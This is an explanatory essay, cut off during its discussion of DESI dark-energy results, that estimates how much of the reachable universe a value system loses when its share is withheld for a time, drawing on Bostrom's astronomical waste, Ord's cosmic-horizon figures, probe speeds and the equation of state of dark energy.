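# How much of the cosmos a value system loses when its share is delayed

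## What it means to delay a value system's share

The resources of the reachable universe are all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, estimates that they span roughly 20 billion galaxies. Writers on the long-term future have asked how groups with different aims might divide these resources, and often describe this as a division among value systems. A value system is a set of aims, held by some group or agent, about how to use resources. Its share is the part of the reachable resources that its holders would direct if the other parties included them in the division.

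Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, bargaining with animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, describes a split in which people with common-sense moral views keep the Milky Way and total utilitarians take every other accessible galaxy. In both examples, every party gets something. A harder case is a group that the others would prefer to exclude from the bargain, at least for now.

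Suppose the holders of one value system would direct a tenth of the reachable universe, but the other parties judge the system abhorrent and refuse it that tenth for 1,000 years, after which they will reconsider. Their judgement may be wrong. Suppose the system's holders want to create enormous numbers of minds, each only barely happy. On totalism, the view that a population is as good as its total welfare, this could be an excellent use of a galaxy. On a critical-level view, a life adds value only if its welfare is above some threshold and subtracts value if it is below, so the same galaxy could be a catastrophe. The 1,000-year delay is an invented example, but *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay in favour of careful moral thinking before anyone settles space, uses these two views to show how much leading theories can disagree about what an ideal world looks like.

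Under postponed inclusion, the others withhold a value system's share now but may grant it later. The argument for making its holders wait is that a wrongful exclusion can be corrected. If the others have misjudged the value system, they can admit it in year 1,000. But if they admit it today and it turns out to be as bad as they feared, they have to take back a tenth of the universe from people who are already spreading through it. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* similarly argues that an agreement covering all of humanity becomes far harder to reach once separate groups have rushed to settle space independently.

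History gives some support to this caution. As *For A Deep Reflection* points out, a society that had reached the stars a few hundred years ago might have taken slavery along, and one that left sixty years ago would have taken segregation. But those societies would also have decided which value systems were abhorrent, and they could easily have included the abolitionists'. Forethought worries about a related present-day problem, in which a majority bans things that it cares little about but a minority values highly. Past moral errors are therefore a reason to be careful about both whom to admit and whom to keep out, which is why postponement looks more attractive than a permanent ban.

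The common reply, which draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of astronomical waste, is that even a temporary exclusion forfeits astronomical value. Astronomical waste is the value lost while cosmic resources go unused. According to the entry on *astronomical waste* at the discussion site LessWrong, the energy irrecoverably wasted in one year could have run a civilisation like ours for many billions of years. Losing a tenth of the universe for 1,000 years is equivalent to a hundred such years of waste.

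But some of the reply's force comes from using the term "astronomical waste" loosely. Pablo and Leo, who edited the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the subject, note that people who use the term usually mean failed expansion, as when an asteroid wipes out humanity. Strictly, the term refers to expansion that happens late. A group that gets its tenth after 1,000 years is late, and the loss from that delay has to be calculated.

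### Why some galaxies can never be reached

While the holders of a value system wait for their share, stars burn through their fuel with nobody using the light, and distant galaxies pass out of reach.

The space between distant galaxies is expanding. Ord compares the galaxies to marks on a stretching rubber band, because a galaxy twice as far away recedes twice as fast. Gravity holds smaller structures together despite the expansion, so the Milky Way will keep its 54 companions in the Local Group. Everything outside the group is drifting away from it.

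Because ordinary distances between galaxies keep growing, it helps to use comoving distance, which is ordinary distance divided by how much space has stretched relative to today. If a galaxy is 5 billion light years away now and 10 billion light years away when space has doubled in scale, its comoving distance is 5 billion light years at both times. On a comoving map, galaxies stay nearly fixed and the traveller slows down as space expands. A light ray always crosses one light year of ordinary distance per year, but once space has doubled in scale, that is only half a light year on the map.

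The limit on travel comes from the fact that the expansion is accelerating. In the standard cosmological model, lengths will eventually double about every 12 billion years. During each doubling, a light ray covers half the comoving distance that it covered during the one before. Call the first stretch 1. The total is then

$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{8} + \dots = 2,$$

so a ray that travels forever still covers only a finite distance on the map. Galaxies beyond that distance are out of reach for good. No ship can do better, because no ship can outrun light.

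Ord calculates that a signal sent now can reach galaxies up to about 16.5 billion light years away, and he calls the region within that distance the affectable universe. It contains less than 5% of the galaxies that we can currently observe. Galaxies begin to recede faster than light closer in, at around 14.4 billion light years, but light sent today will still reach some of the galaxies beyond that distance.

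A signal that leaves later can't reach as far on the map, because space has already expanded more by the time it sets out. The affectable universe therefore shrinks by about one part in 5 billion for each year of waiting. All of this assumes that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, keeps a constant density, as it does in the standard model. If the expansion were not accelerating, a signal could reach any distance on the map given enough time, and the affectable universe would have no such edge.

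### Three measures of the same loss

How bad a delay looks depends heavily on what the loss is compared with. To illustrate with invented round numbers, suppose the reachable universe has 10 billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each, so the excluded system's tenth is 1 billion galaxies. Suppose also that its holders lose one in every million of their galaxies because of the 1,000-year wait.

They have then lost 1,000 galaxies, or 100 trillion stars. If each star could have supported 10 billion people, those stars had room for a trillion trillion people at any one time. In absolute terms, nothing in human history comes near this loss. However, it is one part in 10 million of all reachable resources and one part in a million of the system's own share. The holders still have 999,999,000 galaxies.

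It's worth putting this next to two cases in which the share never arrives.

| Invented case | Galaxies lost | Fraction of all reachable resources | Fraction of the system's own share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A share of one tenth, received after 1,000 years | 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a million |
| A share of one tenth, never received | 1 billion | 1 in 10 | all of it |
| A share of one millionth, never received | 10,000 | 1 in a million | all of it |

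The bottom row shows how the middle measure can mislead. A small group there loses everything it would ever have had, but this is a tiny fraction of all reachable resources. Its loss in galaxies is only ten times the loss in the top row, which the holders there would hardly notice. For a dispute about excluding a value system, the fraction of its own share that it loses seems like the most informative of the three measures.

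Ord argues that for most purposes the relative scale is what matters, and a little algebra shows why. Say the share is worth $V$ if its holders set out today. Waiting loses a fraction $d$ of it, but what people learn in the meantime improves the use of the remainder by a fraction $g$. The share is then worth

$$(1-d)(1+g)\,V,$$

which is more than $V$ whenever $g > d/(1-d)$. For a tiny $d$ this is practically the same as $g > d$. The size of the universe has dropped out. With the invented figures, a plan that is better by slightly more than one part in a million makes up for the loss of 100 trillion stars.

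This calculation assumes linear values, on which twice the resources are always twice as good. It also assumes that waiting achieves something. If $g$ is zero, the delay loses 1,000 galaxies for no gain, however many remain. The absolute number of galaxies lost also matters when the loss is compared with something that doesn't grow with the size of the universe, such as a hardship for people alive now. But that number alone can't show that a delay is a net loss, because at this scale the gains from a slightly better plan are astronomical too.

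### Loss to the world and loss to one system

Astronomical waste is the loss of resources that nobody uses. When a star shines on empty space, everyone who had a use for its light is worse off, whatever their aims. The holders of an excluded value system can also lose a star because another group has taken it. That star isn't wasted, because its occupants are getting what they want from it, and the loss falls only on those who wanted it for something else.

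One of these losses can be large while the other is small. If everybody waits for 1,000 years, the excluded group and its rivals all lose roughly the same small fraction, which is a loss to the world. If the rivals go ahead and keep the extra tenth for good, the excluded group loses its whole share, even though the world wastes less than it would have if everyone had waited. Figures for unused starlight greatly understate the damage to the excluded group in this second case, because they measure the world's loss.

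(The rivals could not actually occupy a tenth of the universe in 1,000 years. The Milky Way alone is about 100,000 light years across, so even at the speed of light they would have crossed a hundredth of it. They could set out first, however, and may therefore arrive first.)

How much a group loses when others use its share depends on how far their aims overlap. Tomasik scores outcomes for his ecologists and welfarists from 0 to 100. If they fight with even odds of winning outright, each side's expected score is 50. Under an alternative deal, the welfarists eliminate 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care least about, such as insects that the big animals don't depend on, but keep some copies of everything for diversity. He guesses that this deal would score about 60 for each side. So a group may still get much of what it wants from land that its opponents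 partly control, if those opponents try to accommodate it.

Forethought is less hopeful about value systems that are linear and don't discount the future. Sometimes one use of resources serves two views. A society of blissful and wise people, for instance, might please both those who care about bliss and those who care about wisdom. But if each side's ideal use of matter is very specific, a compromise is unlikely to give either much more than it would get by using its own resources separately. In the essay's example, two believers agree that worship matters enormously but disagree about which deity to worship. Despite their similar views, they have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

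The holders of the excluded system in the running example are probably in a similar position. As totalists, they would see some good in a galaxy of very happy people because it contains welfare, though this may be only a small fraction of the welfare they believe the galaxy could have produced.

### What separates one delay from another

The length of the wait therefore tells one fairly little about the size of the loss. The answers to these questions tell one more:

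- **Who waits?** Everyone might hold off from settling space while they think, or the excluded group might wait alone while the others go ahead.
- **What happens to the share in the meantime?** The others might leave it untouched, look after it while running down some of its energy, or take it for themselves. Tomasik thinks that the easiest time to divide the reachable universe is before the first self-replicating probes leave. The factions could then take separate regions, or agree on one compromise payload to send everywhere. A group that is absent from this negotiation has to rely on a promise. *Stratified Utopia*, an essay on allocating different parts of the cosmos to different values, gives one reason why such a promise might fail: agreements made today may not bind whoever is around in the far future. Its author also raises the possibility that a region is much easier to defend than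 to capture. That would help an existing division to last, but a group left out of it could then hardly take its share by force if the others broke their word.
- **What does the system value?** For linear values, losing a millionth of the resources means losing a millionth of the value. Many ordinary human values don't work like this. The author of *Stratified Utopia* reports that the part of him that likes weekend parties is indifferent to whether the universe is ten times larger. Other values attach to particular places, such as Jerusalem, Mecca or the Ganges, and no number of equivalent sites elsewhere would do. People with values of that kind could lose 1,000 distant galaxies without minding at all, and lose nearly everything they care about if someone else rebuilt one city.

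## Bostrom's estimate of the lives lost to unused starlight

Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* puts a number on what the world loses while nobody uses the stars. He asks how many people those stars could support if a technologically mature civilisation already had them, and he counts the absence of those people as the cost of delay. The estimate covers only the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxy groups and clusters to which the Milky Way belongs. It has four steps:

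1. The supercluster contains about $10^{13}$ stars.
2. A planet-sized computer running on the energy of one star could perform about $10^{42}$ operations per second.
3. A human brain performs about $10^{17}$ operations per second, so one star could run $10^{25}$ simulated minds at once.
4. All the stars together could run $10^{38}$ minds. If each life lasts a century, the loss is $10^{38}$ lives per century of delay.

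A century is about 3 billion seconds, so the loss is roughly $3 \times 10^{28}$ lives per second, which Bostrom rounds to about $10^{29}$. *The Astronomical Sacrifice Dilemma* calculates that, at that rate, a delay of a tenth of an attosecond (a tenth of a billionth of a billionth of a second) loses about as many lives as there are people on Earth today.

A one-second delay loses one second's use of the entire supercluster, even though settlers would need many millions of years to cross it. If they set out a second later, they reach every star a second later, and each star's light goes unused for one more second.

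Bostrom also gives an estimate for readers who doubt that a simulated mind is a person. If each star supports $10^{10}$ biological humans, the supercluster has room for $10^{23}$ of them, and the loss is still over $10^{13}$ lives per second of delay.

### Which of the inputs are guesses

The inputs to Bostrom's estimate are all rough, and the computing power per star is probably the roughest. Landauer's principle sets a ceiling on it, because erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy proportional to the temperature. Centauri Dreams' *A Black Cloud of Computation* (2021) gives the limit at 300 kelvin, a warm day on Earth, as $3.5 \times 10^{13}$ bit operations per erg. The Sun emits about $4 \times 10^{33}$ ergs per second, so a computer that caught all of its light could erase at most about $10^{47}$ bits per second at that temperature. Bostrom's figure is around 100,000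 times lower.

It is also far above what existing hardware could do with the same light. Eddison, Marsden and colleagues (2017), in *Matrioshka Brain*, calculate that layers of solar panels around a star could generate $9 \times 10^{18}$ times the power of Sunway TaihuLight, then the most powerful supercomputer on Earth. TaihuLight managed about 125 petaflops, or $1.25 \times 10^{17}$ operations per second. At the same efficiency, the star would run about $10^{36}$ operations per second, a million times fewer than Bostrom assumes. (A TaihuLight operation involves many bits, so the comparison with Landauer's limit is loose.)

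The brain figure is also a guess, and it relies on a philosophical assumption. According to the entry on *astronomical waste*, the count only works if consciousness and whatever else matters morally about a brain depend on how the brain is organised, not on what it is made of.

Ćirković's earlier paper, *Cosmological Forecast and Its Practical Significance*, puts the loss at about $5 \times 10^{46}$ lives per century, hundreds of millions of times more than Bostrom's number. Ćirković assumes that a future civilisation could turn 10% of the light the supercluster emits in a century into computation at about 3 kelvin, nearly the temperature of empty space. He divides the result by $10^{23}$ bits, the physicist Freeman Dyson's figure for the complexity of a human being. Bostrom set this estimate aside because he wanted a lower bound and knew of no technology that could use the energy nearly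 as efficiently.

Bostrom later raised his numbers. In *How big is the cosmic endowment* (2014), an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence*, he assumes circuits that work close to Landauer's limit, extends the count to every star that fast probes could reach, and gets a minimum of $10^{58}$ lives over the whole future.

### The loss as a fraction

Bostrom states the cost of delay in lives and leaves the fraction to the reader, but it takes only one division. Suppose the supercluster's resources last a billion years, which is 10 million centuries. The total is then $10^{38} \times 10^{7} = 10^{45}$ lives, and a century of delay loses

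$$\frac{10^{38}}{10^{45}} = \frac{1}{10^{7}},$$

or one part in ten million. Most of the guesses have cancelled. If a star can run only a millionth as many minds as Bostrom thinks, both the loss and the total are a million times smaller. The biological version gives the same fraction, since it loses $10^{23}$ lives out of $10^{30}$.

The lifetime of the resources does not cancel out of the calculation, and a billion years looks like a cautious choice. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) puts the last conventional star formation trillions of years away, and the smallest red dwarfs should burn for as long. But we can't simply divide by a trillion, because the brightest stars die first and the light available per year will fall. The entry on astronomical waste uses a different argument, which it credits to Paul Christiano. The universe is about 10 billion years old, so it would be surprising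 if natural processes were destroying more than about one part in 10 billion of its potential each year. That is one part in 100 million per century, a tenth of the loss under the billion-year assumption.

The group excluded for 1,000 years in the earlier example therefore loses between one part in 10 million and one part in a million of its starlight, if nobody else uses that starlight and the group gets its share at the end.

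### Why Bostrom prefers safety to speed

Bostrom argues that cutting existential risk, the probability that humanity dies out or permanently ruins its prospects, by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He therefore does not conclude that humanity should rush into space, even though he estimates that each second of delay loses $10^{29}$ lives.

The reason is that galaxies last for billions of years. Let $p$ be the probability that civilisation survives to use the stars, $r$ the improvement in that probability, $D$ the delay and $T$ the lifetime of the resources. The delay exactly offsets the improvement when

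$$p = (p+r)\left(1-\frac{D}{T}\right), \quad\text{so}\quad D = \frac{r}{p+r}\,T.$$

A probability can't exceed 1, so $D$ is always at least $rT$, which is 10 million years when $r$ is one percentage point and $T$ is a billion years. If the chance of survival is about half, one extra percentage point is worth nearly 20 million years.

No policy under discussion would delay settlement by nearly that long, so on this accounting almost any real reduction in risk outweighs the delay. The entry on astronomical waste makes the same comparison for a ten-year delay, which loses perhaps a billionth of the attainable value. A 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe loses a thousandth in expectation, a million times as much.

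The same trade-off applies to a single group's share. On the billion-year assumption, excluded holders who wait 1,000 years lose a millionth of their starlight. An extra one-in-a-million chance of never receiving their share would be about equally bad for them.

### What a star loses by burning

So far, lost starlight has stood for all the lost resources, but a star radiates very little of its mass, and nearly all of it remains when the star goes dark. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, calculate that a star like the Sun turns about 0.068% of its mass into radiation over its life. Ord puts the figure for stars in general at under 0.1%.

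That matters if a civilisation can get energy out of the mass. Ord's example is dropping matter into a black hole, where it spirals inward through a disk, heats up and gives off 5.7% of its mass as light. This is around 80 times what the star would have radiated by fusion.

The table shows how much two civilisations lose by arriving late at a Sun-like star that shines steadily for 10 billion years. One can only collect the star's light, while the other can also feed what is left of the star to a black hole afterwards. The percentages combine the two figures above and exclude the galaxies that pass out of reach in the meantime.

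| Years of unused burning | Loss if only starlight is usable | Loss if the star's mass is usable too |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 8.5 billion |
| 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 850,000 |
| 1 billion | 10% | 0.1% |
| 10 billion | all of it | 1% |

The loss from a 1,000-year wait is tiny in either column, but the difference between the columns becomes important for very long waits. After 10 billion years, a civilisation that lives on starlight arrives to find a dead star, whereas one that can harvest mass has lost about 1% of what it could have had.

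Ćirković's figures allow a similar check for the whole supercluster. He puts its ordinary matter at about $10^{15}$ solar masses and its luminosity at several trillion times the Sun's. At that brightness, its stars convert less than one solar mass into light each year. Over a century, they use up less than one part in 10 trillion of the supercluster's ordinary matter, though in Bostrom's calculation that century of starlight could have supported $10^{38}$ lives.

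However, nobody knows how much of the matter is really usable. Ord points out that about 98% of all matter is either dark matter, which we don't know how to interact with usefully, or gas spread so thinly between the galaxies that it may be impossible to collect. Feeding stars to black holes also has obvious engineering obstacles. And some aims need atoms more than energy. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that about 2.5% of the matter going into new stars currently ends up in black holes, where it can still yield energy but can't be built into anything. (Fusion partly helps here, because it turns hydrogen into heavier elements that may be better for building computers.)

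### Whether waiting could pay

Sandberg and colleagues also argue that a civilisation which wants as much computation as possible should wait. The cosmic background radiation is cooling as the universe expands, and Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit falls with the temperature. In about 1.4 trillion years the background will reach a floor of around $10^{-30}$ kelvin. A joule saved until then could power up to $10^{30}$ times as many bit erasures as a joule used today. If this is right, the starlight that escapes during the wait is trivial compared with the gain.

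Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) reply in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that we should count negentropy rather than energy, because negentropy is what a computer uses up. Negentropy is the gap between a system's actual disorder and the greatest disorder it could have. One bit of it erases one bit of error at any temperature. For example, an engine running between a hot object and a cold one can power the erasures and push the resulting disorder into the cold object, without using the sky as a heat sink. This works until everything within reach has settled at a common temperature, and today's universe, full of hot stars and cold gas, is far from that state. Until then, a civilisation gains nothing by delaying its computations.

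The reply seems strong, although Bennett and colleagues warn that their model leaves out features of a real expanding universe. A group waiting for its share shouldn't count on a colder universe to make up for the wait, because a star shining into empty space permanently destroys negentropy without any benefit to the group.

### Objections to counting people who never exist

Many readers will find it absurd to compare a tenth of an attosecond with everyone now alive. A person who dies has lost something, but it's hard to say who the victim is if a person never comes into existence.

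Bostrom addresses his calculation to utilitarians who accept totalism, for whom a world with fewer happy lives is worse even if nobody in it is harmed. (He argues separately for those who care only about people now alive.) Someone who rejects this way of adding up welfare has no reason to accept the $10^{29}$ as a count of losses. But the holders of an excluded value system may still lose from the delay by their own standards, even if unborn people count for nothing. For example, if they want galaxies full of art or worship, they get slightly less of it.

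Another objection is that human lives may be the wrong unit. A commenter on Bostrom's 2014 excerpt points out that digital minds might be copyable, close to immortal and capable of much more intense experiences than ours, or might form swarms in which no individual matters. Counting them in human lives could then be meaningless. Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold* explicitly assumes that "human-life-equivalents" will remain a meaningful moral unit over cosmological timescales. The objection is a serious problem for the absolute number of lives lost. It matters much less for the fraction lost, because on linear values a century of delay loses one part in ten million of whatever the stars could have produced.

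Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* raises the question of whether the lives would be worth living, or whether settlement would lead to a dystopia. Bostrom's argument depends on the answer, because he counts the missing lives as a loss on the assumption that they would be good. The 2014 excerpt ends with the importance of making sure that they are. If the average life in space would be worse than no life, each year of delay would be a gain of the same fraction rather than a loss.

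The parties in the running example disagree in the same way. The excluded group's members are totalists, so they regard a century without their barely happy minds as a loss of one part in ten million. Opponents who hold a critical-level view would welcome a century without those minds.

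## Galaxies that pass out of reach with each year of waiting

Each year of waiting takes about one light year off the affectable universe's radius of 16.5 billion light years. A ray of light that leaves Earth a year from now will always be one light year behind a ray that leaves today, measured in comoving distance, so it ends up one light year short of where the first ray does.

What matters for a share is the number of galaxies, which depends on the volume. Removing a thin layer of thickness $\Delta r$ from a sphere of radius $r$ removes the fraction

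$$\frac{4\pi r^2\,\Delta r}{\tfrac{4}{3}\pi r^3} = \frac{3\,\Delta r}{r}.$$

The affectable region has a radius of 16.5 billion light years and loses a layer one light year thick each year. That is one part in 5.5 billion of its volume, which Ord rounds to one part in 5 billion. His unrounded count of affectable galaxies is 17.5 billion, so about 3 galaxies are lost each year, or thousands of stars every second.

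The figure of 3 galaxies a year is an average, because all the galaxies in a cluster pass out of reach at about the same time. The Virgo cluster has around 1,000 members. If a cluster of that size passed out of reach, the loss would equal more than 300 years of average losses.

In the running example, the excluded group waits 1,000 years and loses about one part in 5.5 million of its share to the horizon, or a little over 300 of its nearly 2 billion galaxies. It loses roughly as much to unused starlight over the same period.

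For very long waits, we can't just multiply the yearly loss by the number of years. As space expands, a light year of ordinary distance covers less of the comoving map, so the radius shrinks more slowly. The sphere is also smaller by then, so each light year that it does lose is a larger fraction of what remains. Ord's figures take both effects into account:

| Length of the wait | Fraction of the affectable universe lost |
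|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 10 million years | 0.2% |
| 50 million years | 1% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
| 1 billion years | about 20% |
| 10 billion years | about 80% |
| 150 billion years | everything outside the Local Group |

In the last row, light can no longer cross the gap between the Local Group and its nearest neighbours, and 55 of the 20 billion galaxies remain within reach. Other calculations put this isolation 100 billion or 175 billion years from now. Ord concludes that there is no real cause to rush, and that even a delay of tens of millions of years may not matter much proportionally, though a billion years clearly would.

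### Which galaxies a late start loses

The galaxies lost in a short wait are the ones that settlers would have reached last. With Ord's values for the expansion, light leaving today would take about 290 billion years to reach a galaxy 1,000 light years inside the edge of the affectable universe. Every galaxy lost in a 1,000-year wait would take light at least that long to reach. By the time anyone got there, all the Sun-like stars that shine today would be long dead. Ord calculates that light could reach half of the affectable galaxies within 30 billion years and 90% within 60 billion.

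Settlers who leave late also arrive late at the galaxies they can still reach, and the delay grows as space expands. Space will stretch about sixfold over the next 30 billion years, so a group that leaves 1,000 years late will reach a galaxy 30 billion years' travel away about 6,000 years late. On a 60-billion-year journey, the delay grows to about 34,000 years, which is still less than a millionth of the travel time.

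The loss also depends on where the share is. The figure of one part in 5.5 million applies if the group's galaxies are spread evenly throughout the affectable universe. If the group had the nearest tenth, it would lose nothing to the horizon for about 13 billion years. If it had the outermost tenth, all the losses would come from its share, so it would lose one part in 550,000 over 1,000 years and have nothing left after about 600 million years.

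Some proposals divide the universe by distance. In Forethought's split, the common-sense group keeps only the Milky Way, so it could wait as long as it liked without losing anything to the horizon. The total utilitarians would bear all the loss. A party that expects others to admit it late therefore has a reason to ask for nearby galaxies.

### Why slower ships lose the same fraction

So far the travellers have moved at the speed of light, which no ship can do. Suppose instead that a ship keeps up a constant fraction $f$ of light speed. Over any period it covers $f$ times the distance that light does, so it can reach $f$ times as far. A year's delay also costs it only $f$ light years. The yearly loss is then

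$$\frac{3f}{f \times 16.5 \text{ billion}} = \frac{1}{5.5 \text{ billion}},$$

the same as for light.

At 10% of light speed, for example, a ship can reach 1.65 billion light years. The sphere within that distance has a thousandth of the volume of the affectable universe and contains around 20 million galaxies. Settlers at this speed lose about one galaxy for every 300 years they wait, compared with 3 galaxies every year at light speed. But they start with far fewer galaxies, so the fraction lost each year is the same, one part in 5.5 billion. Slower ships make every group's share much smaller, but they don't increase the fraction of it lost to delay.

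Ord thinks that this holds fairly well down to about 2% of light speed. Below that, ships can't travel more than about 300 million light years, and on such scales matter is too clumpy for the calculation to work. The fraction lost would depend on where the nearest clusters are. Below about 0.2% of light speed, a ship starting from Earth may not escape the Milky Way. The Local Group also becomes cut off sooner for slower ships, after around 80 billion years at 2% of light speed, compared with 150 billion for light.

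The expansion of space slows down anything that coasts. Ord assumes that ships maintain a constant speed by keeping their engines running or by breaking the journey into many stages and getting back up to speed at each stop.

### Leaving later in a faster ship

On Ord's model it's easy to compare the value of speed with the value of an early start. A ship that leaves after a wait of $t$ years reaches a distance of $f(r-t)$, where $r$ is 16.5 billion light years, as long as the wait is short enough for the radius to shrink by one light year a year. If the wait makes the ship faster by a fraction $s$, the later departure reaches just as far when

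$$(1+s)(r-t) = r, \quad\text{so}\quad t = \frac{s}{1+s}\,r.$$

For a speed gain of 0.1%, $t$ is about 16 million years, so a fleet that spends that long improving its engines will reach as many galaxies as one that leaves today.

A 1,000-year wait is worthwhile if it makes the ship faster by about one part in 16.5 million. For a ship at half the speed of light, that's 9 metres per second, about as fast as a person can sprint. Ord says a year's delay would be worth it for a speed gain of one part in 5 billion. That is more than three times the gain needed for a one-year delay, since volume grows with the cube of the speed just as it shrinks with the cube of the radius.

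Speed is worth so much because the journeys last for billions of years. A faster ship gains ground throughout the journey, while a head start stays fixed. Suppose one ship leaves at 80% of light speed and another leaves a million years later at 99%. The second ship catches the first after about 4.2 million light years. The Virgo cluster is 50 million light years away, so the later ship reaches it first, along with nearly everything beyond it.

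In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) describe how a civilisation might send probes directly to every reachable galaxy. Each probe carries a replicator, a machine of about 30 grams that can build copies of itself from local material. Machines at home launch the probes, so they need no fuel to depart, but they do need fuel to stop, which limits their speed. Armstrong and Sandberg pair each speed with a type of rocket that could plausibly brake from it.

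| Launch speed | Braking rocket | Distance reached (billion light years) | Fraction of light's reach | Galaxies reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | nuclear fission | 4.0 | 26% | 116 million |
| 80% | nuclear fusion | 7.6 | 49% | 762 million |
| 99% | antimatter | 13.3 | 86% | 4.13 billion |

The totals are lower than Ord's partly because Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies. They also use slightly different values for the expansion of the universe, which give light a reach of about 15.5 billion light years.

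Going from 50% to 99% of light speed slightly less than doubles the speed. For Ord's constant-speed ships, this would give about eight times as many galaxies. In the table it gives 36 times as many, because Armstrong and Sandberg's probes coast. Heyl (2013), in *The Long-Term Future of Space Travel*, derives the rule for a coasting object, which is that

$$\frac{v/c}{\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}} \times a$$

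stays constant, where $v$ is the speed relative to nearby galaxies, $c$ is the speed of light and $a$ is the scale factor, the size of space relative to today. The first part of the expression is proportional to momentum, so a probe has lost half its momentum by the time space has doubled in scale.

A probe that started at 50% of light speed slows to 28% when its momentum halves. One that started at 99% slows only to 96%, because an object close to the speed of light can lose a lot of momentum with little loss of speed. The slower probe therefore falls well short of the halfway mark it would have reached at constant speed, while the faster one gets nearly as far as if it had never slowed down. Waiting still loses about the same fraction as before. For the 50% probe, Armstrong and Sandberg's equations give a loss of roughly one part in 5.5 billion for each year of delay.

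This suggests that a civilisation should do the research first and then travel as fast as it can. Suppose it can already build fusion rockets but needs a billion years to develop antimatter ones. Waiting loses about 20% of the galaxies within reach, but the faster probes reach more than five times as many, so the civilisation ends up with over four times as many galaxies as if it had left at once. A billion years is also a very pessimistic guess at how long the research would take.

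The launch needn't add much to the delay. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine taking Mercury apart to build solar collectors around the Sun, which they estimate would take about 31 years if each batch of collectors powered the mining for the next. The full set of probes would then need at most about six hours of the Sun's output. If replicators had to weigh 500 tonnes each, the fusion version would take 11,400 years, but that delay would lose only about two parts in a million of the reachable universe. These times are very speculative because the designs rely on technology that nobody has built, but the loss would still be small if the estimates were a thousand times too short.

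The argument for waiting has limits. No probe can travel faster than light, so a civilisation whose probes already travel at 99% of light speed could reach at most about 56% more galaxies with better engines, and it has much less to gain by waiting. Research also doesn't always require everyone to stay at home. Settlers could take the nearest galaxies first and use their resources to develop faster ships for the rest. Sending a slow probe now doesn't prevent anyone from sending a fast one later.

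The argument also assumes that somebody does the research and lets the excluded group use it. The group could gain overall if the others developed better engines during the 1,000 years and shared the designs. If the others kept the designs to themselves, or used the time to take the galaxies, the group's loss could be far larger than these figures.

### What happens if dark energy changes

All of these numbers depend on dark energy keeping a constant density. Cosmologists describe how it behaves with a number called the equation-of-state parameter, $w$, which is its pressure divided by its energy density. If $w$ is fixed, the density changes with the scale factor as

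$$\rho \propto a^{-3(1+w)}.$$

Ordinary matter has $w = 0$, so its density falls to an eighth when distances double. Dark energy with $w = -1$ keeps a constant density as space expands. If $w$ is between $-1$ and $0$, it thins out, but more slowly than matter does. If $w$ is below $-1$, it becomes denser.

The comoving distance that light can still cover, measured in light years, is

$$r = \int_1^\infty \frac{c\,da}{a^2 H(a)},$$

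where $H$ is the expansion rate. Once dark energy dominates, $H$ is proportional to the square root of its density, and the quantity inside the integral is proportional to $a^{(3w-1)/2}$. The integral has a finite value only if this exponent is below $-1$, which means that $w$ must be below $-1/3$. That is also the condition for dark energy to make the expansion accelerate.

The table shows the result for several fixed values of $w$, using Armstrong and Sandberg's figures for the current expansion rate and amount of dark energy.

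| $w$, if it never changes | How far light can still go (billion light years) | Loss per year of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| $-1.1$ | 13.4 | 1 in 4.5 billion |
| $-1$ | 15.5 | 1 in 5.2 billion |
| $-0.8$ | 22 | 1 in 7.4 billion |
| $-0.6$ | 39 | 1 in 13 billion |
| $-1/3$ or above | no limit | none |

If dark energy is weaker, with an equation-of-state parameter $w$ between $-1$ and $-1/3$, the affectable universe still has an edge, but it's farther away. The excluded group then loses a smaller fraction of the affectable universe with each year of waiting.

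If $w$ stayed at $-1/3$ or above, no galaxy would ever pass out of reach. Ord still doubts that this would give anyone unlimited resources. Journeys to the farthest galaxies would take so long that most of the matter in those galaxies might have decayed before anyone arrived. In a large enough universe, an expanding civilisation would also eventually meet others expanding towards it, and its territory would end there. A delay could therefore still lose resources, even if every galaxy stayed within reach.

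If $w$ stayed below $-1$, the scale factor would become infinite in a finite time, an event called the Big Rip. As it approached, the expansion would tear apart clusters of galaxies, then galaxies, planets and finally atoms. With $w$ fixed at $-1.1$, this would happen in a little over 100 billion years, too soon for anyone to use a red dwarf's light for trillions of years. But the horizon would be only about 13% closer than with constant dark energy, and waiting 1,000 years would put about one in 4.5 million of the reachable galaxies out of reach.

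### The evidence from DESI

The strongest recent evidence that dark energy is changing comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps galaxies from a telescope in Arizona. Sound waves in the early universe left pairs of galaxies slightly more likely to be a particular distance apart, about 500 million light years today. Astronomers can use this distance as a ruler. Its apparent size at different distances from us shows how fast space was expanding at different times.

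Abdul Karim, Aguilar and colleagues (2025), in *DESI DR2 Results II*, measured the ruler with more than 14 million galaxies and quasars. Their data alone fit constant dark energy well, but the best fit disagrees with the one from the cosmic background radiation by 2.3σ. The symbol σ stands for a standard deviation, which measures how surprising a result would be if it were due only to random error. A 3σ result should happen by chance about once in 370 attempts. Physicists usually ask for 5σ, a chance of less than one in a million, before claiming a discovery.

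Abdul Karim and colleagues found that a model in which dark energy changes over time fits the two sets of data better, at a significance of 3.1σ. They then added observations of Type Ia supernovae, exploding stars so similar in true brightness that their apparent brightness indicates their distance. This changed the significance to between 2.8σ and 4.2σ, depending on the supernova catalogue.

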